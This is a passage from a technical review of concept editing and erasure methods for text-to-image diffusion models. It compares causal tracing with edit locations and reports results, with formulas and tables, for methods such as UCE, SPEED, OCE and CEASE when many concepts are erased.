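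BLOCK did better than both closed-form methods in most of these tests, but UCE removed more objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5. BLOCK works best on concepts that were in the transcoder's training prompts. When Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on only five of the ten styles, BLOCK kept the removed style out of 71.2% of pictures for those five and 52.6% for the other five.

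## Does knowing where a concept sits tell us where to edit?

ROME and DiffQuickFix both find the layer that holds a piece of knowledge, then rewrite that layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this approach on language models by tracing and editing the same facts. They found that tracing a fact gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The evidence from text-to-image models is more mixed, partly because the editing methods change a layer in very different ways.

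### Tracing and editing the same fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing in GPT-2 XL using averages over many facts. These averages can agree even when the results for individual facts don't. For example, tracing might peak at layer 4 for half of the facts and at layer 8 for the other half. If those peaks are broad enough to overlap at layer 6, the average trace may peak there even though no individual trace does.

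Hase and colleagues therefore looked at each fact separately. They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured what share of the lost probability this recovered. Recovery peaked at different layers for different facts, with peaks scattered across the model's 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

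They then made a ROME edit for each fact at layer 6 and at eight other layers between 1 and 28. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer, the score of an edit is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

so an edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.505 has achieved half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5.

If tracing were a guide to editing, a fact's edits should score higher at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression over all the edits gave the same answer:

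| Information used to predict the edit's score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% doesn't mean that one layer is far better than all the others. Most of the variation must come from the gap between the last layer and the rest. That gap probably arises because ROME writes the new fact at the last subject token, and after the final layer no attention remains to carry it to the end of the prompt, where GPT-J produces its answer. Since nearly all the other edits succeeded, there was also little variation left for the tracing results to explain.

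On other measures, the choice of layer leaves more variation unexplained, but the tracing effect accounts for little of it. For rephrased prompts, layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For neighbouring subjects, the share explained rose from 1.1% to 1.5%. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the main analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, on GPT-2 XL, and with a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero. These results cover only short English statements and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so they may not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

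The best layer also depends on what the edit should leave unchanged. Hase and colleagues found that editing later layers usually disturbed the model's general description of the subject less, although later layers tended to do worse on most of their other measures.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

Tracing and ROME differ in their inputs and goals. A trace starts from a noisy prompt and brings back the true answer, while a ROME edit starts from a clean prompt and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks to see whether this difference explained the mismatch:

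| Task | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard task) | Clean | Make a false answer likely |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the answer to the noisy prompt likely |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make the true answer unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make the true answer likely |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as a trace. When five layers were fine-tuned for this task, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. That 3.2-point gain was the largest for any combination of task and method. With ROME, the gain for fact forcing was only 0.3 points. Fact erasure is the closest of these tasks to removing a style from an image generator, and there tracing added no more than 0.3 points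 with any method.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where a change can override that information, which may be possible before or after the layers that normally supply it. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They acknowledge a difficulty with this hypothesis: a transformer's layers aren't interchangeable, since swapping them badly damages the model. They also think tracing was useful for finding the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

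### When the traced and editable layers agree

Average tracing effects can correlate very closely with editing success. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in masked words over several passes. They edited every run of four consecutive layers and compared each run's success rate with its average tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream.

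In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early and middle layers, but edits still worked in much later ones. A faulty trace is unlikely to explain this, because Park and Jo also located the facts with gradients and by switching off MLPs, and both methods ranked Dream's layers almost exactly as tracing did.

These correlations, even the one in LLaDA, are compatible with the results for GPT-J, because Park and Jo averaged over facts and traced one set of facts but edited another. The correlations are also less precise than they look. Neighbouring runs share three of their four layers, which makes both curves smooth, and smooth curves that rise and fall together can easily have a high correlation. Where edits work almost equally well in many places, as in Dream, small differences in success can change the ranking.

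The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the largest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a small masked diffusion model, that effect was largest at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

An edit can fail even at a well-chosen layer, so failure is weak evidence that the edit was made in the wrong place. At the layers that worked best for LLaDA, edits succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. In LLaMA, the left-to-right model that Park and Jo paired with it, success fell only from 98% to 89%. The adapted MEMIT computed its target value with the whole answer masked, but LLaDA reveals a longer answer gradually, so it also has to work from partly filled versions. When Park and Jo included such versions in the search for the target value, success on four-token answers rose to 73%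 at the same layers.

### Traced and editable layers in Stable Diffusion

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one editing method appears to support tracing and three appear to contradict it:

| Method | Layers it edits | Tracing result for those layers | Where the edit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | One self-attention layer of the text encoder | Only layer 0 restores the picture | Only at layer 0 |
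| ReFACT | One MLP of the text encoder | No single MLP restores the picture | At all tested layers, 0 to 10 |
| TIME and UCE | All 16 cross-attention layers of the UNet | Single layers mostly fail to restore the picture | In all 16 layers together |

A toy model shows how these results can all be true. Suppose a network has twelve layers, and each adds 1 to a score for Van Gogh's style when the prompt is "Van Gogh". That prompt scores 12, while "painting" and a corrupted prompt both score 0.

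| Intervention | Change in score | Comparable method |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one layer in the corrupted run | 0 to 1 | Causal tracing |
| Give one layer its output for "painting" | 12 to 11 | DiffQuickFix |
| Give one layer whatever output works best | 12 to 0 | ReFACT |
| Give every layer its output for "painting" | 12 to 0 | TIME and UCE |

In the third row, the chosen layer has to contribute −11 to cancel the other eleven. Tracing would find no important layer in this network, yet an editor could remove the style by changing any one layer. In a real text encoder, the first layer's output also affects the later layers, so the first layer has more than a twelfth of the influence. This may be why both tracing and DiffQuickFix single it out.

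Tracing and DiffQuickFix agree partly because both replace a layer's output with one that the same layer produces for another input. Tracing does this in a corrupted run and shows that layer 0's output is sufficient to bring the style back. DiffQuickFix does it in an otherwise normal run, and the loss of the style shows that layer 0's usual output is necessary. Together, these results are good evidence that the picture depends on layer 0, but weaker evidence that the layer stores the style, since it may only identify the painter.

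ReFACT searches for any output that produces the edit, so its success at layers 7 and 9 is compatible with a trace that finds nothing there. ROME also searches for its value, which may be why it succeeds at almost any layer of GPT-J. If so, the success of a language-model edit that copies its value from another subject, as DiffQuickFix does, should match the tracing results more closely. Hase and colleagues did not test such an edit.

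The apparent conflict over cross-attention comes from comparing one layer with sixteen, like the first and last rows of the example.

LocoEdit is a fairer test of localization because LocoGen chooses the layers to edit using an intervention much like the edit itself. But *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* gives only a few example pictures as evidence that editing the chosen layers works better than editing all of them, and in DeepFloyd the edit failed even at the layers LocoGen found. Editing every layer can also be more effective. UCE, which does this, was better than LocoEdit at removing objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, though Kumar and colleagues chose LocoEdit's layers there with a cruder test than LocoGen.

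### Weights that produce or suppress a concept

Tracing and LocoGen both change what a layer receives or puts out. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, instead asked what would happen if they set individual weights to zero. Let $J$ measure how strongly the model produces a concept. For a weight $w_i$, they approximate the loss from removing it by

$$J(w) - J(w \text{ with } w_i = 0) \;\approx\; w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

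A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 has a score of 0.1, so removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.1. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the weights for a given input. An earlier method estimated such scores by removing random sets of components and fitting a linear model, and it needed 100,000 trials to explain a single prediction of an image classifier.

To erase an object, Nguyen and colleagues define $J$ as the squared difference between the noise that the UNet predicts with the object's name as the prompt and with an empty prompt. They then set the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores to zero. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same ten object classes that Gandikota and colleagues had used for UCE, and applied it to one type of UNet layer at a time. The table gives average recognition rates from an image classifier:

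| Change to the model | Erased object recognized | Other nine objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Zero weights in feedforward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Zero weights in self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Zero weights in cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Zero weights in residual layers | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| UCE in cross-attention | 3.3% | 78.9% |

Editing cross-attention with UCE erases objects far better than zeroing weights in the same kind of layer, even though the zeroing experiments alone would suggest that cross-attention is a poor place to erase an object. Zeroing can only remove what a weight contributes, and many concepts may share that weight. UCE calculates new weights that map one concept's vector to a different output. The difference in results on the same objects is some of the clearest evidence from an image generator that the best place to edit depends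 on the kind of edit.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is "localized in a small number of components", while Basu and colleagues find that it is distributed across the UNet. Both can be true because the claims use different units, and a concept can depend on a small share of the weights and still involve most of the network. Nguyen and colleagues limit how many weights they remove from each row of each matrix, which spreads the removed weights over many layers.

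The weights they remove aren't exclusive to one concept either. Recognition of the other objects fell by seven points, and removing Rembrandt's style could also affect Caravaggio's. Results on newer models were uneven. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed at most 0.03% of the weights, which reduced nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 748 to 95 in Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 514 to 157 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

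Some weights have negative scores, so removing them should make the concept stronger. Nguyen and colleagues found these weights by measuring how well the model predicted the noise in five real photographs of each object. Zeroing the most negative weights raised recognition of cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6% and of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. Recognition of the other objects fell by about three or four points.

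We should expect negative scores in almost any network, because training has to balance many images and is unlikely to leave every weight at its best value for chain saws. The size of the improvement is more informative, but it doesn't show that those weights specifically suppress chain saws. They may improve other images while making this one worse.

Amplifying the negative weights, which suppress an object, can also erase it. When Nguyen and colleagues doubled these weights, recognition of the target fell to 3.5% on average and recognition of the other objects fell to 70.6%. Zeroing the positive weights in the same experiment gave 1.6% and 70.4%, so two different sets of weights could support nearly the same edit. The result depended heavily on the size of the change. Multiplying the negative weights by 1.5 had almost no effect, while multiplying them by 3 reduced recognition of the other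 objects to 35.8%.

Causal tracing would have trouble finding these suppressing components. It identifies states that bring a concept back, and the clean state of a suppressing component should instead weaken it.

### Comparing traces and edits concept by concept

Saying that Van Gogh's style "sits" in a layer can mean that one can read the style from the layer's output, that the picture depends on that output, or that changing the layer's weights can remove the style. Each claim needs its own experiment. A classifier can test the first, tracing tests a form of the second, and editing tests the third. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, also urges care about what one concludes from finding information in a network.

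The comparisons for DiffQuickFix, ReFACT and LocoEdit use results pooled over several concepts to choose or judge layers. Hase and colleagues tested whether differences between the traces of individual facts predict where edits to those facts will work, but none of these comparisons runs the same test for individual concepts. Pooling could hide much of the variation between concepts, which appeared in the results for individual painters in DeepFloyd and PixArt-α.

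A per-concept test could trace a hundred artists at every layer of the text encoder, then edit each artist at each layer separately. The regression from the GPT-J study would show whether an artist's trace helps predict how well an edit works once the layer is known. The traces would need graded scores, because the pass-or-fail cut-off that Basu and colleagues used marks the same encoder layer for every attribute, which leaves no variation to correlate with edit success. Running the test with both DiffQuickFix and ReFACT would also show whether traces predict success better for edits that copy a value than for edits that search for one.

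Such a test would take a lot of compute, since each restored state requires new images, and using several random seeds per prompt would multiply their number. Gradients could reduce the compute needed for the tracing part. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes a way to use gradients to score how much each component contributes to an attribute that differs between two generated images. In the paper's examples, swapping the outputs of the highest-scoring components from one generation into the other moved the second image towards the first. These scores are approximations, so a per-concept study would still have to check a sample of them by restoring the states.

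## How many concepts can be edited before other images suffer?

A company that receives removal requests from artists, celebrities and rights holders may have to erase hundreds of concepts from the same model. With UCE, ordinary images kept their quality after 100 erasures but degraded severely somewhere between 100 and 500.

Gandikota and colleagues measured this with a list of 1,000 artists. They erased some of the artists in a single calculation, put all the others in the preservation set, and generated pictures for everyday MS-COCO captions:

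| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, in this case the edited and unedited models' pictures for the same caption and starting noise. It rises from the first edits, so the pictures change long before they get worse. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a "critical mass of artists" to keep its general abilities. UCE's formula offers a more mechanical explanation.

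### Overlapping text vectors

UCE's change to a matrix contains one term for each erased concept, so the output for an ordinary token vector $x$ shifts by

$$\sum_{i\in E} (v_i^* - Wc_i)\,(c_i^\top N^{-1}x),$$

where $N$ is the sum of $cc^\top$ over the erased and preserved concepts together. In this experiment the two lists always add up to the same 1,000 artists, so $N$ stays the same however many of them the edit erases. Moving one more artist to the erasure list just adds one more term to the sum.

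The number in the second bracket is zero only if $N^{-1}$ removes all overlap between $x$ and the artist's vector, which it rarely does. One such term may be too small to notice, but the terms from many edits don't have to cancel. If "art" is the anchor for every artist, all the gaps $v_i^* - Wc_i$ end at the same point, and they will tend to point in similar directions if the artists' own outputs are alike.

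The last row of the table is close to an extreme case. With "art" as the anchor for all 1,000 artists and nothing on the preservation list, the formula reduces to

$$W' = v_{\text{art}}\Bigl(\sum_i c_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} N^{-1},$$

which is one column times one row. Every token in every prompt would then produce a multiple of the same vector, and the UNet could hardly tell "bicycle" from "giraffe". The multiple of the identity that UCE adds to keep $N$ invertible softens this effect.

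The length of the text vectors also sets a limit. They have 768 coordinates in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a matrix can meet at most 768 independent conditions exactly. A total of 1,000 artists exceeds that, however they are divided between edited and preserved. Least squares then spreads the error over both groups. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a positive lower bound on the resulting error for the preserved concepts.

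### Three methods from 2024

The first attempts to go further kept the least-squares core and added something to it. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented EMCID, which edits MLPs in the text encoder. For each concept, it first searches for an MLP output that makes the source prompt resemble the destination prompt in two ways: in the encoder's end-of-text vector and in the noise that the UNet predicts. It then inserts all the results together:

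$$W' = W + \alpha\,(V_1 - WK_1)K_1^\top\bigl[(1-\alpha)K_0K_0^\top + \alpha K_1K_1^\top\bigr]^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, and $K_0$ holds keys from a large set of ordinary image captions. This is MEMIT's update with a weight $\alpha$, set to 0.5 by default, that balances new edits against old associations. EMCID repeats the calculation in several layers, from shallow to deep. Xiong and colleagues report successful edits of up to 1,000 concepts and built a benchmark that replaces up to 300 ImageNet classes with similar ones.

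After its closed-form step, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each erased concept. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that its storage therefore grows with the number of concepts. RECE repeats UCE's calculation. After each round, it looks for text vectors that still bring the concept back and edits those too, which adds more conditions to a problem that already has many.

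### Directions that the preserved concepts don't use

Li and colleagues' method, SPEED, requires the preserved concepts to stay exactly where they are. Let the columns of $C_0$ be their text vectors. A change $\Delta$ leaves all of them alone if $\Delta C_0 = 0$, which means that it responds only to directions at right angles to every preserved vector. These directions form the null space. To find them, SPEED decomposes $C_0C_0^\top$ into its singular vectors and collects those with a singular value of zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. The product $\Pi = \hat U\hat U^\top$ then removes from any vector the part that the preserved concepts use. With the erased concepts as the columns of $C_1$ and their anchors as the columns of $C_*$, the objective is

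$$\min_\Delta\; \lVert (W+\Delta\Pi)C_1 - WC_*\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta\Pi\rVert^2 .$$

For a single concept $c$ with anchor $c_*$, the solution is

$$\Delta\Pi = \frac{W(c_*-c)\,(\Pi c)^\top}{1+\lVert\Pi c\rVert^2}.$$

This is TIME's one-token formula with $\lambda = 1$ and $\Pi c$ in place of $c$. The double-projection method of Zhang and colleagues leaves out the 1 in the denominator, so the erased concept reaches its target exactly. Its other projection is used to choose the target. An editor can list several harmless concepts instead of one anchor and take the point in their span closest to $c$, which usually makes the necessary change smaller.

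Preserving concepts exactly can require a large update. The size of the double-projection update is the gap between old and new output divided by the length of $\Pi c$. If only a tenth of the concept's length lies outside the span of the preserved vectors, the update must be ten times as large as it would be with an empty preservation list, and words on neither list may shift a lot. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this method gives the same matrix as UCE without $\lambda$, and therefore the same large shift in the unlisted vector. SPEED's extra 1 limits the size of the update but leaves such a concept only partly erased.

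A long preservation list also uses up the directions available for edits. The null space has 768 minus $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is the number of independent preserved vectors. Preserving 700 independent vectors exactly leaves room for at most 68 independent erasures, and preserving 768 leaves none. An editor can make room by treating small singular values as zero, but then the preserved outputs change again. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the edit protects only the $k$ strongest directions, a preserved output moves by at most the $(k+1)$-th singular value of $C_0$ times a factor that depends on the size of the edit.

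SPEED therefore shortens the list before using it. It computes the edit once without any preservation, measures how far each listed concept would move, and keeps only those that would move more than average. It then adds variations of the remaining vectors, shifted in the directions that change $W$'s output least, so that they still mean roughly the same thing. It also keeps the output unchanged for vectors such as the start marker, which is the same in every prompt, so changing its output would affect every picture.

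Zhang and colleagues tested double projections on one concept at a time, so their results show how precise a single edit can be but not how many edits a model can take before other images suffer. In the object tests where UCE had left golf balls and some other classes visible, a classifier recognized the erased object after double projections in 0.8% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.0% from FLUX. In FLUX, recognition of the other classes fell by 0.6 percentage points after double projections and 2.2 after UCE. For five painters' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP recognized the erased style in 11.7% of pictures after double projections and 14.5% after UCE, down from 79.5%. Recognition of other styles fell by 0.5 points after double projections and 1.1 after UCE.

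### Changing the outputs instead of the inputs

All these methods add something to $W$. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* proposes multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ instead, which rotates or reflects every output of the layer in the same way. The case for this rests partly on a small experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving the weights made little difference, and rotating all the columns of $W$ together changed the subject of the picture, while rotating each column separately ruined its quality. The basic objective of the method, OCE, is

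$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\; \lVert QWC_1 - WC_*\rVert^2 + \lVert QWC_0 - WC_0\rVert^2 .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has had an exact solution since 1966. The columns of $A = [WC_1, WC_0]$ are the vectors to be rotated, and the columns of $B = [WC_*, WC_0]$ are their targets. Because $Q$ doesn't change lengths, minimizing $\lVert QA-B\rVert^2$ is equivalent to maximizing the trace of $Q^\top BA^\top$. If $BA^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition, the best choice is $Q = UV^\top$.

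A rotation also preserves distances. Two celebrities whose outputs differ before the edit will differ by just as much afterwards, so $Q$ can't send both to the output for "person". It can't send even one of them there if "person" itself has to stay in place. For larger lists, OCE therefore drops the exact targets. It pushes the span of the erased outputs away from directions at right angles to the anchors' outputs, while preserving other concepts one by one. According to the paper, an erased concept may then end up between meanings instead of at its anchor.

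OCE also protects the average of $cc^\top$ over all the tokens in 30,000 MS-COCO captions, much as ROME uses the statistics of Wikipedia text. The paper compares it with earlier methods on celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same prompts and the same face detector for all of them. Each method erased its whole list at once, and 100 other celebrities served as the test of preservation. FID here measures the distance from the unedited model's pictures:

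| Method | Erased faces recognized (%), 10 erased | 100 erased | Other faces recognized (%), 10 erased | 100 erased | FID, 10 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.4 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | – | – |
| UCE | 2.5 | 58.7 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 17.4 | 28.1 |
| MACE | 1.9 | 8.0 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | 20.9 |
| RECE | 0.3 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 21.8 | 90.4 | 140.1 |
| SPEED | 3.2 | 5.2 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 11.0 | 18.4 |
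| OCE | 0.6 | 3.4 | 96.9 | 94.4 | 11.2 | 18.3 |

With 100 names, more than half of the faces UCE was meant to erase were still recognizable. The 2023 scaling table doesn't show this because it covers only ordinary captions. RECE erased nearly everyone, including many people it should have kept. The same conflict between conditions can thus lead to failed erasure or to damage to other pictures.

SPEED and OCE both did much better than UCE, but the table doesn't clearly show which of the two is better. Each recognition rate comes from 500 pictures, so gaps of less than two points could easily be due to chance. Both methods took about five seconds to edit 100 celebrities, compared with half an hour for MACE, although SPEED's time doesn't include preparing its preservation list.

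Besides the rotation, OCE's results also depend on the caption statistics and the looser objective. Without the caption statistics, its FID when erasing 100 celebrities rose from 18.3 to 22.8, and 6.7% of the erased faces remained recognizable. With exact targets instead of the looser objective, 7.6% of the faces remained recognizable.

Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, also multiply $W$ from the left, but they take their directions from the image network at work. Their method, CASE, runs a few prompts for the unwanted concept and for concepts to keep, and records what each cross-attention layer puts out during denoising. From these recordings it builds one projection matrix $P_F$ for the directions to forget and another, $P_R$, for those to retain. The new weights are

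$$W' = \bigl(I - P_F(I-P_R)\bigr)W .$$

The edit leaves outputs within the retained directions unchanged. For any other output, it keeps the part that lies in those directions and subtracts from the rest whatever overlaps with the unwanted concept.

Moon and colleagues used CASE to erase three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. A vision-language model then detected the erased style in 20.7% of pictures, down from 65.5%, and the other styles in 60.1%, down from 63.6%. With UCE, it detected the erased style in 37.2% and the other styles in 14.0%. Moon and colleagues also erased up to 100 styles together, without a list of concepts to retain. At 1, 10, 50 and 100 styles, the gap between the CLIP scores for kept and erased styles was larger with CASE than with the other methods tested.

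In one of their experiments, they removed Pikachu while increasing the number of prompts to retain from 0 to 180, and the erasure weakened as the list grew. Pikachu soon came back with directions taken from text vectors, but the erasure weakened more slowly with directions from the recordings. It is less clear why the same matrix should suit the keys, because the recordings are weighted averages of values, and the coordinates of keys and values needn't correspond.

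### When requests arrive one at a time

In practice, removal requests may arrive at different times, so an operator may have to edit the same model repeatedly. This is harder than erasing all the concepts at once, because each new calculation protects only the concepts on its own preservation list and can disturb earlier erasures.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* analyses how the errors build up. An edit to a single token vector has rank one, so one can write edit number $i$ as $a_ib_i^\top$. The vector $b_i$ determines how strongly a token triggers the edit, and $a_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. After $n$ edits, the output for an unrelated token vector $x$ has moved by a vector whose squared length is

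$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_i a_i(b_i^\top x)\Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}(b_i^\top x)(a_i^\top a_j)(b_j^\top x).$$

For 100 edits, this sum has 100 terms in which $i$ and $j$ are equal and 9,900 in which they differ. If each edit moves the output by one unit, the total move is 10 units when all the moves are at right angles to one another and 100 units when they all point the same way.

Erasing celebrities one after another is closer to the bad case because every edit has the same anchor, "person". If each edit slightly changes the output for "person" itself, it adds another error to every prompt that has something in common with that word. Tu and colleagues show a related effect in example pictures, where Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing a person as more celebrities are erased.

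The remedy, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED's closed-form edit of the value matrices. It requires $\Delta_i c_* = 0$, so no edit can move the output for the shared anchor. It also uses the running sum of all past edits, without storing each one, to find the main directions in which they have moved the outputs. When these edits noticeably affect the current target, CEASE removes the part of the new edit that points in those directions.

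The tests erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A vision-language model then tried to name the people in the pictures, and FID again measured the distance from the unedited model's pictures, this time for 1,000 ordinary captions:

| Method | Erased celebrities named (%) | Retained celebrities named (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 241.4 |
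| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0 | 0.3 | 47.5 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 |

UCE's perfect erasure score is meaningless here because the model could no longer draw anyone recognizable. Sculpting Memory, which trains the model for each request, kept ordinary scenes nearly as close to the originals as CEASE did but failed to preserve the celebrities it was meant to keep.

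CEASE preserves other concepts better than SPEED partly because it erases its targets less completely. After each method erased 100 objects and characters, CLIP still recognized 11.8% of them with CEASE and 5.7% with SPEED. It recognized 71.0% of the retained ones with CEASE and 66.2% with SPEED. When the methods erased 100 artistic styles, CEASE's FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) was 50.3, compared with 188.8 for SPEED and 42.5 for Sculpting Memory. On retained styles, CEASE had the lowest FID of all the methods, 38.7, compared with 109.2 for Sculpting Memory.

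Most of the improvement for celebrities comes from protecting the single word "person". With that constraint alone, the model used to evaluate the images recognized 65.2% of the retained celebrities, and FID fell from 107.2 to 48.6. Also steering each edit away from past ones improved the results only slightly.

The paper also measured the accumulated shift, which didn't reliably predict picture quality across methods. UCE ended with slightly smaller shifts than CEASE on ordinary captions and on an erased celebrity, even though its pictures were far worse. One possible reason is that the measurement covers only the value matrices, while UCE also changes the keys.

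An operator who still has the original weights and a list of past requests can avoid much of this problem. A joint edit of 100 concepts takes seconds, so the operator can edit the original model again with the longer list each time a request arrives. Sequential editing matters more for someone who has only the edited model, or once the list is too long for a joint edit.

### Larger models and sparse weights

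Almost all tests with 50 or more concepts use Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of models from 2022. The main exception is CEASE, whose results also hold for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The papers on OCE and CASE include trials on FLUX, but only with single concepts. It is therefore unclear whether a limit of 100 or 500 concepts applies to current generators.

There is some reason for doubt even with SDXL. Its text vectors have 2,048 coordinates, which should leave more room for separate edits. But *Empty SPACE* reports that closed-form edits often fail to remove even one style from it. The paper attributes this to the number of key and value weights in cross-attention, which grows from 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million in SDXL. Its method, SPACE, forces most of these weights to zero. It minimizes

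$$\mathcal L(W') + \mu\sum_{i,j}\lvert w'_{ij}\rvert ,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is UCE's objective with an added penalty on changes to the matrix, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the method favours zeros. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so no single formula solves the problem. SPACE alternates between a small step that lowers $\mathcal L$ and a step that moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of −0.06 becomes exactly zero. A thousand rounds take less than two minutes and leave 80–90% of the cross-attention weights at zero. As a side benefit, the compressed file of edited weights shrinks from 630 to about 190 megabytes.

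The tests on styles in SDXL cover at most three artists at once. The table shows how often CLIP still recognized each style, in per cent:

| Edit | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| UCE, erasing Van Gogh | 86 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| SPEED, erasing Van Gogh | 92 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| SPACE, erasing Van Gogh | 72 | 88 | 58 | 74 |
| UCE, erasing Van Gogh and Monet | 82 | 86 | 100 | 96 |
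| SPACE, erasing Van Gogh and Monet | 68 | 74 | 92 | 88 |

SPACE weakened Van Gogh's style more than the other closed-form methods in the table did, but CLIP still recognized it in most pictures. When SPACE erased only Van Gogh, Picasso's style weakened even more than Van Gogh's, so part of the effect may be a general loss of detail from setting so many weights to zero. Running the same number of rounds without the sparsity penalty didn't remove Van Gogh's style, which suggests that the zeros contribute to the erasure. Making the matrices equally sparse without targeting any painter would show how much of the loss is specific to Van Gogh.

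SPACE reduced the number of SDXL pictures flagged for nudity from 61 to 16, while UCE reduced it to 37 and SPEED to 51. In Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from SDXL, raising $\mu$ from 0.025 to 0.04 lowered the number from 48 to 19, but it also nearly tripled the distance between edited and unedited pictures for unrelated prompts, measured by a metric related to FID.

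## Is an erased concept gone from the model?

Most erasure tests prompt an edited model with a concept's name and count how often the concept still appears in the images. A low count shows that the name now rarely produces the concept, but the model might still be able to generate it from some other input.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two things that an erasure might do. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt, so "Van Gogh" leads to some other picture while the network keeps its ability to paint like Van Gogh. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept itself unlikely, whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model produces picture $x$ with no prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability of the prompt $c$ given that picture.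 Then

$$p(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c \mid x).$$

For pictures in Van Gogh's style, avoidance lowers $p(c \mid x)$ and removal lowers $p(x)$. Either change stops the model from producing such pictures when someone types the painter's name.

Avoidance and removal should give different results when the model gets information about the style by another route, such as a half-finished painting to complete. The model should be able to finish the painting in that style after avoidance, but not after removal. Removal should also do more harm to the model's versions of related painters' styles, because it changes the model's ability to draw features they share.

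### What an edited matrix can remove

The way UCE works makes redirection the expected result. With the erasing target $v_i^* = Wc_i^*$, where $c_i^*$ is the anchor concept, its formula becomes

$$W' = WM, \qquad M = I + \sum_{i\in E}(c_i^* - c_i)\,c_i^\top N^{-1},$$

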